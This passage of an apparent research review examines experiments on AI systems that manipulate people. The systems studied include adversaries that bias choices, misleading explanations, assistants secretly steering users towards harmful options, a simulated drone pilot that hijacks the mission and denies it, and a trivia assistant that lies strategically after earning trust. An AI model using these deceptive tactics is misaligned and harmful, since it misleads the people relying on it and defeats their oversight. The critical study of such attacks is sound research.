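In the second task, people pressed the space bar when they saw a common shape, such as an orange circle, and did nothing when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. One in ten of the 350 shapes was rare. This adversary had a general model of how people behave but no information about the individual. It moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people in the training data had been more likely to press the space bar by mistake.

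The adversary's ordering led people to make about 23% more errors, but this is the least secure of the three findings. Dezfouli and colleagues collected the data for the two conditions at different times and did not randomly assign people to them. They also excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors. If the adversary's ordering pushed some people over that limit, the exclusions made the effect look smaller than it was.

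The third task was a trust game. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and chose how much to invest with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner could repay any share of the tripled amount, from none to all. One adversary, playing the partner, tried to maximize its own earnings. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it repaid up to 75% to encourage larger investments. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. The other adversary, which aimed for equal earnings, left a smaller earnings gap between the two players than random repayment did.

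### How closely this resembles attacking an adviser

A person working with an AI has a choice somewhat like the one between the two squares. She can follow the AI or her own judgment, and if she gets feedback, she learns which works better. People chose one square more than twice as often as the other, even though both held the same number of rewards. In the Beta model of trust, by contrast, the order of successes and failures makes no difference.

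The model and the result are easier to reconcile than they seem, because people saw only the reward from the square they chose, and the adversary worked largely by hiding rewards on the other one. Someone who sees the AI's answer to every question, and later learns the right answer, can tell when the AI was right even if she overruled it. But if an attack makes her stop consulting the AI, she no longer sees its successes, just as people in the experiment did not see the rewards on the other square, and she may never find out that it has recovered.

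In other respects, the squares task gives an attacker more power than he would have through an AI adviser. The adversary set the reward for each choice, whereas someone who tampers with a bird classifier cannot change the bird's species or the user's knowledge of birds. Participants also had no knowledge to check the results against. A doctor reading a scan has such knowledge, so the 70% figure should not be taken as an estimate of how far an attacker could steer her.

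The trust game is the closest of the three to an attack on an AI adviser, because the adversary built up a good record and then exploited it. But an investor knows that her partner profits from whatever it keeps. Most people assume that an AI adviser is there to help them, so they might take longer to suspect it. The task with the rare shapes is more like an attempt to exhaust a human reviewer, because the adversary controlled when the demanding cases arrived and gave no advice.

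### Later work on steering choices

The squares task and its training data came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to test whether quantitative models or psychological principles are better at biasing people's choices. The competition has since provided something close to a replication. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, analysed its data on 3,521 people, who each made 100 choices under one of the submitted reward schedules. With their own entry, people chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the rate Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary achieved under the same limit of 25 rewards a side.

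The program did so with a handwritten rule instead of a neural network. The rule was based on the idea that people like patterns. At first it rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. If a person tried the other side, the pattern stopped until they returned to the target. The program placed most of the other side's rewards on turns when the target also had one, or at the very end. People in this group were trying to collect as many rewards as they could, but they averaged about 25, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28.

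The program adapted to each person, but that may not have been essential. It beat the best schedule fixed in advance by only about five percentage points, so an attacker who could not watch the victim might still have drawn about 65% of choices to the target.

The competition's organisers ranked a different method first. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports that quantitative models were the most successful, and Technion UK (2025) names the winning one as CATIE, a computational model of choice. The organisers were probably ranking the fixed schedules, a separate category from the adaptive one that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues won. Either way, several different methods produced a substantial bias.

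*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) uses the two-option task and the trust game to test language models instead of human participants. No one appears to have repeated the bird experiment with a group that was not attacked.

In the 2026 conference paper *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied who is easiest to steer. They fitted very small neural networks to behaviour in the two-option task and the rare-shapes task, and examined where each network's preferences settled. Under an adversary's rewards, the preference that remained after repeated unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 to 1.11 in log-odds, or from about 44% to 75% in probability. About 36% of people resisted, and they had started out nearly indifferent between the options.

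People who started lower tended to be more susceptible, with a correlation of −0.60. If susceptibility here means the change from the starting point, some of the correlation arises simply because people who start lower have further to rise. George and colleagues propose that auditors fit such a network to each user's activity logs and flag preferences that drift outside the natural range. An auditor who did this for an AI adviser would still have to determine whether an attacker caused the drift or the adviser had become better or worse on its own.

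## Experiments with misleading explanations and covert persuasion

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, unlike the bird classifier that Lu and colleagues attacked, which gave people only the name of a species. Fan and colleagues call an attack on those reasons an adversarial explanation attack. An attacker could carry it out by changing the prompt template in a hospital's software or rewriting the model's text before it reaches the screen.

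### Trust in wrong answers that come with reasons

For their 2026 experiment, Fan and colleagues recruited 205 people from a US university and Mechanical Turk. Each person saw an AI's answers to 40 multiple-choice questions, with a short explanation of each answer. Ten answers were right (the benign condition) and 30 were wrong (the adversarial condition). People rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said whether they had relied on the explanation, their own knowledge, their attitude to AI or something else.

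A language model wrote the explanations to the researchers' specifications, which varied the kind of reasoning, evidence, tone and format across 126 possible combinations. In one sample question, the AI answers that the epiglottis keeps food out of the airway by moving upward, but it actually folds down. The explanation compares the epiglottis to a "smart lid" and cites a physiology textbook. The comparison is good, but it does not support the answer.

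People said they relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, their average trust was similar for wrong answers (4.53) and right ones (4.59, p = 0.253). When people relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in trust runs from 0.05 points in favour of wrong answers to 0.18 points in favour of right ones, so any difference in these cases was probably small. The p-value of 0.253 does not prove that people trusted right and wrong answers equally.

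But these cases are a selected group, because people gave their reason along with their rating. Someone who recognised an answer as wrong would probably have cited their own knowledge as the reason, so their low rating would not have counted in the explanation group. That group would then have contained a disproportionate share of people who could not tell the answer was wrong. Across all ratings, trust was 0.37 points lower for wrong answers.

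### Testing the trust miscalibration gap

Fan and colleagues measure the success of an attack with what they call the trust miscalibration gap:

Gap = average trust with the adversarial explanation − average trust with the benign explanation

The paper defines the trust gap for one question and one style of explanation, then averages it across questions. A positive gap means that people trust the AI more when it is wrong. The paper reports a positive gap, but the difference across all ratings was −0.37, and the difference was positive only for some kinds of question.

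The gap between ratings of wrong and right answers is a poor guide to how much harm an attacker could do. Someone who rates every answer 7 and someone who rates every answer 1 both have a gap of zero, but only the first is likely to follow bad advice. Even with a gap of −2, someone who rates right answers 7 and wrong answers 5 may trust the wrong answers enough to act on them.

The same problem appears in the results. People who strongly trusted AI at the outset had a gap of −1.17, the most negative of any initial-trust group, so by this measure they were the hardest to fool. Fan and colleagues nevertheless count people with high initial trust among the most vulnerable, because they still gave wrong answers fairly high ratings. (Only about five people were in the "strongly trust" group.)

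The participants made no decisions, so it is unknown who would have followed the wrong answers. The survey also asked how much they trusted the explanation, so a person could have rated a well-argued explanation 5 and still have chosen a different answer.

The gap also cannot isolate the effect of persuasive wording, because every benign answer was right and every adversarial answer was wrong. In the formal definition, the benign explanation has no special framing, so wording and correctness change together. Persuasive wording might have preserved trust that a wrong answer would otherwise have lost. In the description of the procedure, however, both kinds of explanation use the same template. If so, the gap measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. Separating the effects of wording and correctness would require showing some people the wrong answers with ordinary explanations.

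Fan and colleagues conclude that the most persuasive explanations resemble expert communication, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. Citations did well in nearly every subject, which reasonably supports this conclusion. The ranking of individual combinations is much weaker evidence. Equations or proofs appear in five of the ten most persuasive combinations and in all ten of the least persuasive. The researchers used equations only for mathematics and logic questions, which received just 162 ratings of right answers. The 42 combinations that include equations therefore averaged fewer than four ratings each, so chance alone could put one at either end of the ranking.

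### Hard questions and unfamiliar subjects

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
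| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

People were good at spotting wrong answers to easy questions, but on hard ones they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones (p = 0.009). This fits the expectation that people accept wrong answers most readily when they cannot check them. The medical result is worrying for the same reason, although the participants were members of the public, and a doctor would find many of the questions easier.

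Fan and colleagues also report that less educated people were more vulnerable, but in this sample the difference came almost entirely from trust in right answers. People whose highest qualification was a high school diploma rated their trust in right answers at 4.63, compared with 4.94 for those with a bachelor's degree. The two groups trusted wrong answers almost equally, at 4.37 and 4.38. The gap between wrong and right answers was therefore −0.26 for the high school group and −0.56 for the graduates.

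The age results have a similar problem. People aged 55 to 64 had a wider gap than those aged 18 to 24. The researchers interpret this as greater scepticism, but the older group rated wrong answers higher on average (4.75 compared with 4.49).

The tests behind these comparisons treat every rating as independent, even though each person gave up to 40. This matters most when comparing groups of people. For example, only seven people had doctoral or professional degrees, and they gave 267 ratings, so one unusually trusting person could noticeably raise the group's average. The main comparison, of 4.53 with 4.59, does account for repeated ratings by the same person.

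### Forty questions, thirty of them wrong

Three-quarters of the AI's answers were wrong, yet trust fell by only 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over the session. Trust in an answer did not differ significantly depending on whether the previous answer was right or wrong. Trust may have held up because many of the errors were hard to spot and the procedure had no step for showing people the right answers.

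The researchers also found that after ten consecutive ratings of 1 to 3, average trust in the next answer was close to 2.0, while after ten consecutive ratings of 5 to 7 it was above 5.8. They interpret this to mean that detected attacks wear trust down and good answers restore it. But they counted any rating of 1 to 3 as a detected attack, so someone who rates everything low would produce long streaks of these ratings without detecting anything.

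Changes in people's general trust in AI were also mixed. By the end, 10.1% of participants had moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", while 10.9% had moved in the opposite direction.

### Altering the explanation and keeping the answer

Li and Yin, in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), avoided two of these problems by recording decisions and by changing the explanations without changing the AI's recommendations.

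Participants made 15 decisions in one of four tasks: judging whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. The explanations were scores showing how much each feature, such as education or a particular word, counted for or against the AI's recommendation.

Li and Yin first collected decisions from 272 people and trained a small neural network to predict them. The network's accuracy ranged from 65% on the biased-text task to 79% on the reoffending task. A second program started from random scores and adjusted them until the network predicted the decision the attacker wanted, with a penalty if the scores no longer supported the AI's actual recommendation. The attacker needed no access to the AI model, and the behaviour data cost only a few hundred dollars in participants' pay.

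The attacker aimed to make people's judgments discriminatory. In the income task, the altered scores pushed people to judge men as high earners and women as low earners. In the reoffending task, they pushed people to judge Black defendants as likely to reoffend and white defendants as unlikely to. In the text tasks, the judgment the attacker wanted depended on a text's political leaning or on the race of the people it attacked.

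Li and Yin tested the altered explanations on 310 new people and compared them with 603 people who saw explanations from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP. They measured unfairness by comparing error rates between groups such as men and women. For example, if a participant wrongly judged three in ten low-earning men to be high earners, but only one in ten low-earning women, the difference in false positive rates would be 20 percentage points. They also compared rates of false negatives, such as high earners judged to be low earners.

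| Task | People who saw altered explanations | Increase in unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 82 | False positives (p < 0.05) |
| Reoffending | 92 | False positives (p < 0.05) |
| Biased text | 71 | False negatives (p < 0.01) |
| Toxic text | 65 | False positives, marginal (p < 0.1) |

Three of the eight tests, covering two measures in each of four tasks, were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would rarely produce that many, so the attack probably worked, but less consistently than the paper's claim that people are "easily influenced" suggests.

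The AI gave the same recommendations whichever explanation people saw, so its errors cannot account for the difference. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of attacking the explanations fairly well. It does not show whether errors chosen by an attacker do more damage than accidental ones, because the attacker chose none of the AI's errors.

Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice the tampering, but they did not ask participants about it directly. They asked them to rate the explanations on qualities such as usefulness and transparency, and mostly found no significant differences. In the toxic text task, however, people trusted the AI less with altered explanations than with LIME explanations (p < 0.01).

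Similar ratings are also weak evidence that participants overlooked a manipulation they could have detected. The altered scores matched the AI's recommendations about as closely as LIME's did, so participants had little reason to find them stranger than a genuine explanation. Participants who saw only one kind of explanation could not compare the two.

The researchers then used the same method to help people, choosing scores that pushed them towards decisions more likely to be correct. Accuracy improved in three of the four tasks. The scores therefore influenced people's decisions whether or not the scores accurately described how the AI had reached its recommendation.

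### How much the reasons add to a wrong answer

An attacker who can change an AI's answers might not need misleading explanations to deceive people. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, compared wrong answers with and without explanations. In their study, 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI called the headline true or false, and the person could revise their rating. About half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdicts, and the other also saw explanations written by GPT-3, an early large language model.

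A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The verdict therefore accounted for about 70% of the combined effect. The explanations came from GPT-3, which was already old when the paper appeared, and a newer model's explanations might account for a larger share.

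Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison. They suggest that false explanations are more novel or emotional, but a simpler interpretation is that people who start out mostly right have more room to move in the wrong direction. If a person rates a true headline 4, for example, an honest explanation can raise her rating by at most one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by three.

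People who said they knew more about a topic were more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation (p = 0.02). This seems to conflict with Fan and colleagues' finding that people who relied on their own knowledge were better at telling right answers from wrong. But feeling knowledgeable about a topic is different from knowing a particular answer, and neither study tested what people actually knew.

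Faulty logic in the explanations helped people resist false headlines. Their belief in these headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation did not logically support the verdict than when it did. Belief in true headlines did not differ significantly. An attacker could respond by using valid arguments with false premises, which a reader can only catch by checking the facts.

An earlier version of the study, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, also included people who rated trivia, for a total of 1,192 participants. One of its printed examples labels the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The error does not affect the results for news headlines, but it is a reason to be cautious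 about the results for trivia.

### Conversations with a hidden objective

A conversation gives an attacker more opportunities than a single explanation does, because the AI can respond to objections. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed imaginary decisions with one of three assistants, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some people chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle a personal problem, such as a conflict with a friend. Each person worked through three scenarios, each with one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful product might exceed the budget or show signs of being a scam.

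People rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. The neutral assistant tried to help. The manipulative assistant had instructions to secretly steer the person towards a particular harmful option. A third assistant had the same instructions and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and false urgency.

| | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
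|---|---|---|---|
| Products: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Products: favoured a harmful option at the end | 51.6% | 85.1% | 84.2% |
| Products: mentioned signs of influence | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Personal problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problems: favoured a harmful option at the end | 34.2% | 63.0% | 60.2% |
| Personal problems: mentioned signs of influence | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

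The figures for switching include people who moved from one harmful option to another. The rows for the end of the conversation also include people who favoured a harmful option all along. Even with the neutral assistant, about half of the product choices ended with a harmful option, so the hidden objective accounts for roughly 33 percentage points of the 85%.

Sabour and colleagues' conclusion that a hidden objective is enough and that tactics add little is only partly right. Even the assistant without the list of tactics was given each person's personality traits and instructions to consider the associated weaknesses before choosing a strategy. The experiment therefore cannot show what an assistant with only a hidden sales target would achieve.

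The researchers counted the people who said in written comments that they suspected manipulation. They did not ask about it directly, so the true number could be higher. More people mentioned it when the assistant had the list of tactics, but the groups were small and the difference could be due to chance. Most people in every group called their assistant helpful.

People may have been easy to persuade because they had little reason to strongly prefer the best product. The products had no brand names, nobody spent real money, and the scenarios described somebody else's needs. Before talking to the manipulative assistant, people gave the best product an average rating of 6.41 out of 10 and the product the assistant would promote 5.54. Afterwards, the averages were 5.81 and 7.04. The promoted product's rise of 1.5 points was enough to reverse the order. People spending their own money might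 have had firmer preferences or looked up reviews.

### Why covert political persuasion did so much less

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested covert influence over a much longer period. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

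The open-conversation result rules out the simplest explanation, that AI cannot change political opinions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also contradicts that explanation. It found that leading language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people.

The difference between 1 and 21 points therefore probably came largely from how the chatbot delivered its arguments. A chatbot that argues openly can spend the whole conversation on one policy and answer each objection, while a covert one has to wait for the subject to come up, and users may notice if it pushes too hard. The chatbots differed in both secrecy and how much they argued, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

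The assistants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment were also covert, but every conversation was about the choice they were trying to influence. People rated the options again right after the conversation, so the assistant's influence did not have to last to affect the ratings. The figures from the two experiments also measure different things, the share of people who switched options in one and a change in opinion in the other.

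The kind of question probably matters too. Someone who asks which fitness tracker to buy lacks information, so if the assistant says a product has excellent reviews, she may have nothing to weigh against that claim. But she may already have an opinion on an economic policy, based on her values, her experience and the views of people she trusts. A false statistic might change what she believes about the policy's effects without changing whether she supports it.

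These differences also affect how much an attacker needs to achieve. An attacker who wants to change an election needs opinions to stay changed until people vote. One who tampers with medical or financial advice may need to be believed only once, because a patient who takes the wrong dose can be harmed that day. So the small effect on political opinion is little reassurance about factual advice, and the large shifts in product choices do not show that a chatbot could secretly change many votes.

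Covert persuasion might also affect how firmly people hold a view without changing which side they take. In an experiment reported in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI tried to either strengthen or weaken people's political views in open-ended conversations. It reduced their confidence in those views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could increase their confidence. An attacker who only wanted people to doubt their views could therefore succeed even if a survey of their positions found almost no change.

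## Experiments with teams that include a compromised AI member

In the experiments on explanations and persuasion, each person interacted with the AI alone. A group might do better because one member can catch what another misses, or it might do worse because members can pass the AI's errors on to one another. Researchers have put a compromised AI into two kinds of groups, simulated drone crews at Arizona State University and trivia teams in a study by Musaffar and colleagues.

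### A hijacked pilot in a drone crew

The Arizona State researchers ran three experiments in a simulated ground station based on the one for the US Air Force's Predator drone. A three-member crew photographs targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route and sends the pilot each waypoint with its speed and altitude limits. The pilot flies the aircraft. The photographer agrees on an altitude and speed with the pilot, takes the picture, and tells the others whether the picture is good. The crew members communicate only by text message.

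*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) describes the third experiment. The navigator and the photographer were university students who believed that the pilot was a computer program, but it was a trained experimenter in another room. Researchers call this setup a Wizard of Oz study. The experimenter used a restricted vocabulary similar to that of a real synthetic pilot from an earlier experiment. Using a hidden person let the researchers decide exactly when the "AI" would fail, but the crews were dealing with something much clumsier than a current language model.

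Each of the 22 teams flew ten 40-minute missions, four in one session and six in another a week or two later. The first mission had no faults. Each of the other nine included one display fault and one fault in the pilot, and the last also included an attack.

| Problem | What happened | What the team had to do | Times per team | Share overcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display fault | The pilot or photographer lost flight information from the screen | Share the missing information and get a good photo within 400 seconds | 9 | 65% |
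| Pilot fault | The pilot misunderstood a message or left a target before the photo | Repeat the information or send the pilot back | 9 | 64% |
| Hijacking | The pilot flew towards enemy territory and denied it | Report it to "intelligence" | 1 | 41% |

During the hijacking, the pilot headed for a forbidden waypoint while denying that it was the destination. Either of the two students could stop this by texting intelligence, a role played by another experimenter, who would then abort the mission. In training, the experimenters had pointed out this waypoint to the navigators and told them to raise the alarm if the aircraft moved towards it.

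With only 22 teams, the 41% figure (nine teams) has a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 61%, so the hijacking was probably harder to overcome than the other problems, but perhaps not by much.

The figure also counts reports, not suspicions. A crew that saw the aircraft turn the wrong way and argued with the pilot until time ran out would have counted as failing. Some crews may have been reluctant to report the hijacking because doing so ended the mission, and the researchers showed teams their scores alongside the high scores.

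### Why so few crews stopped the hijacking

The obvious explanation is deception. Nobody was trying to hide the mistake when the pilot misunderstood a message, but during the hijacking the pilot's messages didn't match the aircraft's position, and the crew had to decide which to believe.

But the hijacking differed from the other problems in several ways at once. It happened only once, at the end of the last mission, and that mission had the heaviest workload. (McNeese and colleagues place it in the last ten minutes. Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, a thesis on the same experiment, places it in the last twenty.)

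*Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a set of conference slides (Cooke, 2019), reports that over the missions, teams got better at overcoming display faults and worse at overcoming pilot faults. The 64% for pilot faults is an average over nine missions, so it is probably too high a standard for the hijacking, which happened in the tenth. For example, if teams overcame 80% of pilot faults early on and 48% by the end, the average would be 64%, but the gap between the hijacking and a pilot fault in the same mission would be 7 percentage points instead of 23.

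The schedule of faults might also explain part of the decline. According to Lematta, the pilot left a target too early in one of the three pilot faults in the first session and in three of the six in the second. If that fault was harder to fix than a misunderstanding, the teams could have appeared to get worse without changing.

Workload is a more plausible explanation than general tiredness, since the teams' overall performance improved over the missions. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, a study of drone teams in virtual reality, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) warn that teams can fail catastrophically when an AI gives them incorrect feedback, especially under heavy mental load. A photographer with a queue of targets has little time to check the pilot's information about the next waypoint.

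The earlier faults may also have made the attack look like another ordinary fault. By then the pilot had gone wrong nine times for ordinary reasons, and the crew's reference sheets told them to expect it to have trouble with English. Someone who thought the pilot had misunderstood again would repeat the instruction, which was the right response to earlier misunderstandings but would not stop a hijacked pilot. The faults might equally have taught people to watch the pilot more closely, in which case teams would have handled a hijacking in the second mission even worse. The attack came at the same point for every team, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

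*An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2019) leaves the hijacking out of its analysis because it occurred only once. The study measured how long teams took to find a new way of working after a fault and then to adopt it. Teams were more resilient during display faults than during pilot faults, even though they overcame almost the same share of each. Demir and colleagues suggest that display faults were more obvious, that people needed longer to recognise odd behaviour by the pilot, and that they trusted the pilot too much and themselves too little. All three explanations could also apply to the hijacking, but the study's design does not separate them.

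### How the crews communicated

The researchers examined the messages two crews sent during the last mission, one that processed its targets efficiently and one that did not. In the efficient crew, every member sent messages more often during each of the three problems, and the crew overcame all of them, including the hijacking. The other crew also talked more during the display fault and fixed it. But its navigator did not join the discussion during the pilot fault, and its photographer either did not notice the hijacking or did not tell the others what they needed to know.

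The researchers also measured determinism, the extent to which the timing of a crew's messages follows repeating patterns. It was 48% for the efficient crew and 54% for the other. They conclude from their wider work that flexible crews cope better with faults, but a six-point difference between two crews chosen for contrast adds little support for this. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because noticing a hijacking gives a crew something to talk about.

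Lematta tested a related idea on 19 of the crews by counting messages that were new in content, sender or recipient, excluding routine messages about targets. High-performing crews sent an average of 46 such messages per mission, middle-performing crews 22 and low-performing crews 36. Only the difference between the high and middle groups was statistically significant, and only under Lematta's lenient threshold of p < 0.10 (p = 0.053). The low-performing crews also sent many new messages, so novelty alone evidently did not help much.

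The count fell from 43 in the first mission to 26 in the eighth, then rose to 45 in the last. The hijacking was the only new kind of problem after the fourth mission, so it may well have caused the rise, though the heavier workload could have contributed.

The synthetic pilot could also affect how much people told one another. In the second Arizona State experiment, where the pilot really was a program, crews spent more effort asking for information and less volunteering it than all-human crews did. Lematta notes that the program did not anticipate what its teammates needed to know, and that the people seemed to respond by doing the same. If so, a passive AI teammate can discourage unprompted remarks that might expose an attack, such as "we seem to be off course", before any attack has begun.

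### Trust in the pilot

McNeese and colleagues gave the crews a trust questionnaire after the fourth and tenth missions. Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale. They call the drop significant, although the overall difference between sessions in their analysis falls just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.051). Between the two questionnaires, every crew went through six more display faults, six more pilot faults and the hijacking, so the hijacking's contribution to the drop can't be determined.

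People trusted each other more than they trusted the pilot. When asked how comfortable they would be giving a teammate a critical task they could not monitor, they averaged 2.67 for the pilot and 3.63 for the other person. They also wanted a good way to monitor the pilot, averaging 4.18 out of 5. Blind trust alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the missed hijackings. People can be wary of a teammate in general and still fail to check it at a critical moment.

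Low-performing crews were less willing than middle-performing crews to tell the pilot about their own mistakes (3.31 compared with 4.35). On several questions, they also reported trusting each other less than high-performing crews did. McNeese and colleagues write that low trust causes performance problems, but acknowledge that poor performance might lower trust.

A further difficulty is that the researchers grouped crews partly by the number of faults they overcame, and excluded two crews that performed well but overcame few faults. (Lematta instead gives measurement error and extremely low performance as the reasons for two exclusions from the same grouping.) A crew that excels at routine work but handles faults poorly would be an attractive target for an attacker, because its good record would give nobody a reason to worry.

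### An AI that lies to a trivia team

The trivia players learned the right answer after every round, but the drone crews had to work out for themselves whether the pilot was telling the truth.

In the experiment by Musaffar and colleagues, 25 teams of three students and an AI assistant each played 25 rounds. The players agreed on how difficult a question to attempt and answered it individually. They then saw the assistant's answer and discussed the question. Finally, each player divided 100 points of influence among the four team members, including herself. The team's score came from the points its players had given to members who answered correctly.

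Suppose each of the three players gives the assistant 40 points and each person 20. If two of the people are right and the assistant is wrong, the team scores 120 out of 300. If the assistant is also right, the team scores 240, so the assistant's wrong answer lowers the score by 120 points. If the players have become wary and each gives the assistant 10 points and each person 30, the same wrong answer lowers the score by only 30 points.

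The assistant behaved helpfully for the first ten rounds. In each of the last 15, it used a model of the team to predict how the players would distribute their points, then lied or told the truth, whichever it expected to do more harm over the rounds ahead. The attack is self-limiting in the way Fan and colleagues describe, because each lie reduces the influence the assistant would need for later lies to work.

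Musaffar and colleagues tested two versions of the attack. One, deployed against 12 teams, predicted the players' allocations with a cognitive model based on the Beta model of trust. The other, deployed against 13 teams, used a small neural network trained on the behaviour of earlier teams.

The neural-network attacker significantly lowered teams' scores compared with their first ten rounds (p < 0.01). The cognitive-model attacker's effect was not significant (p = 0.12), but the difference between the two attackers was significant (p < 0.05). A summary of the conference version of the paper by Musaffar and colleagues reports drops of 24% and 15%, respectively. The abstract describes both attackers as effective, which overstates the evidence for the cognitive-model attacker. However, with only 12 teams, a real 15% drop could easily have failed to reach significance.

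In the 2026 revision of the paper, the cognitive model predicts the players' allocations better than it did in the first version, and almost as well as the neural network.

### Who lost influence

Teams quickly learned to distrust the assistant. Against the neural-network attacker, the points they gave to its answers fell steadily over the game (p < 0.001 for the trend). Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this distrust came too late to prevent significant harm.

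The teams never learned to favour their best player or discount their worst, so they missed points for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Under the cognitive-model attacker, the best player even tended slightly to lose influence and the worst to gain it.

One possible reason is that the assistant was designed to side with the most accurate player when that player was wrong, so the team might have blamed both. Musaffar and colleagues also consider simpler explanations: people may be slow to revise their opinions of other people, or the three players may have been too similar in ability for anyone to notice a difference. These simpler explanations are at least as likely, since the trends were weak and the experiment included no teams whose assistant lied without choosing sides.

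Players gave the assistant more influence on hard questions than on easy ones. This is sensible when an assistant is honest and knowledgeable, but it also means a lie does the most damage on the questions players are least able to check. In one recorded discussion from an early round, before any attack, the players could not decide between two English counties, and one player leaned towards the assistant's choice only because the assistant had made it.

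### Whether the strategy did the damage

Musaffar and colleagues compared each team's scores under attack with its scores in the first ten rounds. No group of teams played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant, so anything else that changed after the tenth round could have affected the result.

The fall in scores during the attack probably came from the assistant rather than from fatigue or harder questions. In a breakdown of 375 questions, equivalent to 15 teams' games, teams chose hard questions 47% of the time before the attack and 49% during it. Average accuracy rose slightly, from about 42% to 45%.

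The experiments don't show whether careful timing made the assistant more harmful than an unreliable one would have been, because no teams played with an assistant that made as many errors at random. Random errors alone could have done a lot of damage. The summary of the conference paper gives the assistant's accuracy in the first ten rounds as 75%. Suppose that it fell to 40% during the attack, that the assistant held 30% of the influence throughout, and that the people were right 43% of the time. With random errors, the team's average score would fall from 53% of the available points to 42%, a loss of about a fifth, which is in the same range as the falls of 15% and 24%.

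The difference between the two attackers' results is the closest thing to evidence that strategy matters. But if the neural-network attacker lied more often, it could have done more harm without timing its lies any better. The attackers may also have differed in how far ahead they planned, not only in how they modelled the players. According to the summary, the cognitive-model attacker planned to the end of the game and the neural-network attacker planned five rounds ahead.

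The researchers also replayed the teams' records to four language models, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and asked them to distribute the points. All four scored about as well as people, and did significantly worse in the attacked rounds even though their instructions mentioned that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose. The human players had no such warning. Scores fell most for the two reasoning models, partly because they had scored highest before the attack. The models tested were current in early 2025. The replay used a fixed sequence of answers, so the attacker could not adapt to the models. Some fall in score was also almost unavoidable once one of the four team members was wrong more often.

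### Noticing an attack as a group

The trivia teams appeared much better than the drone crews at noticing a compromised AI, but they had an easier task. They saw the assistant's mistakes confirmed round after round, whereas a drone crew had one chance and no one to tell them that the pilot's denial was false. Trivia players also did not need to suspect an attack, because giving fewer points to an assistant that keeps getting things wrong is the right response whether it is malicious or just inaccurate. The assistant's declining influence therefore shows that players lost confidence in it, but they may never have suspected an attack.

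One suspicious member could also do more in the drone crew than in the trivia team. Either person in the crew could end the attack with a single message, whereas a trivia player could withdraw only her own points. If each of the three players gives the assistant 40 points and one then cuts her share to zero, the assistant's influence falls from 40% to 27% (80 of the 300 points). To reduce it further, she has to persuade the others.

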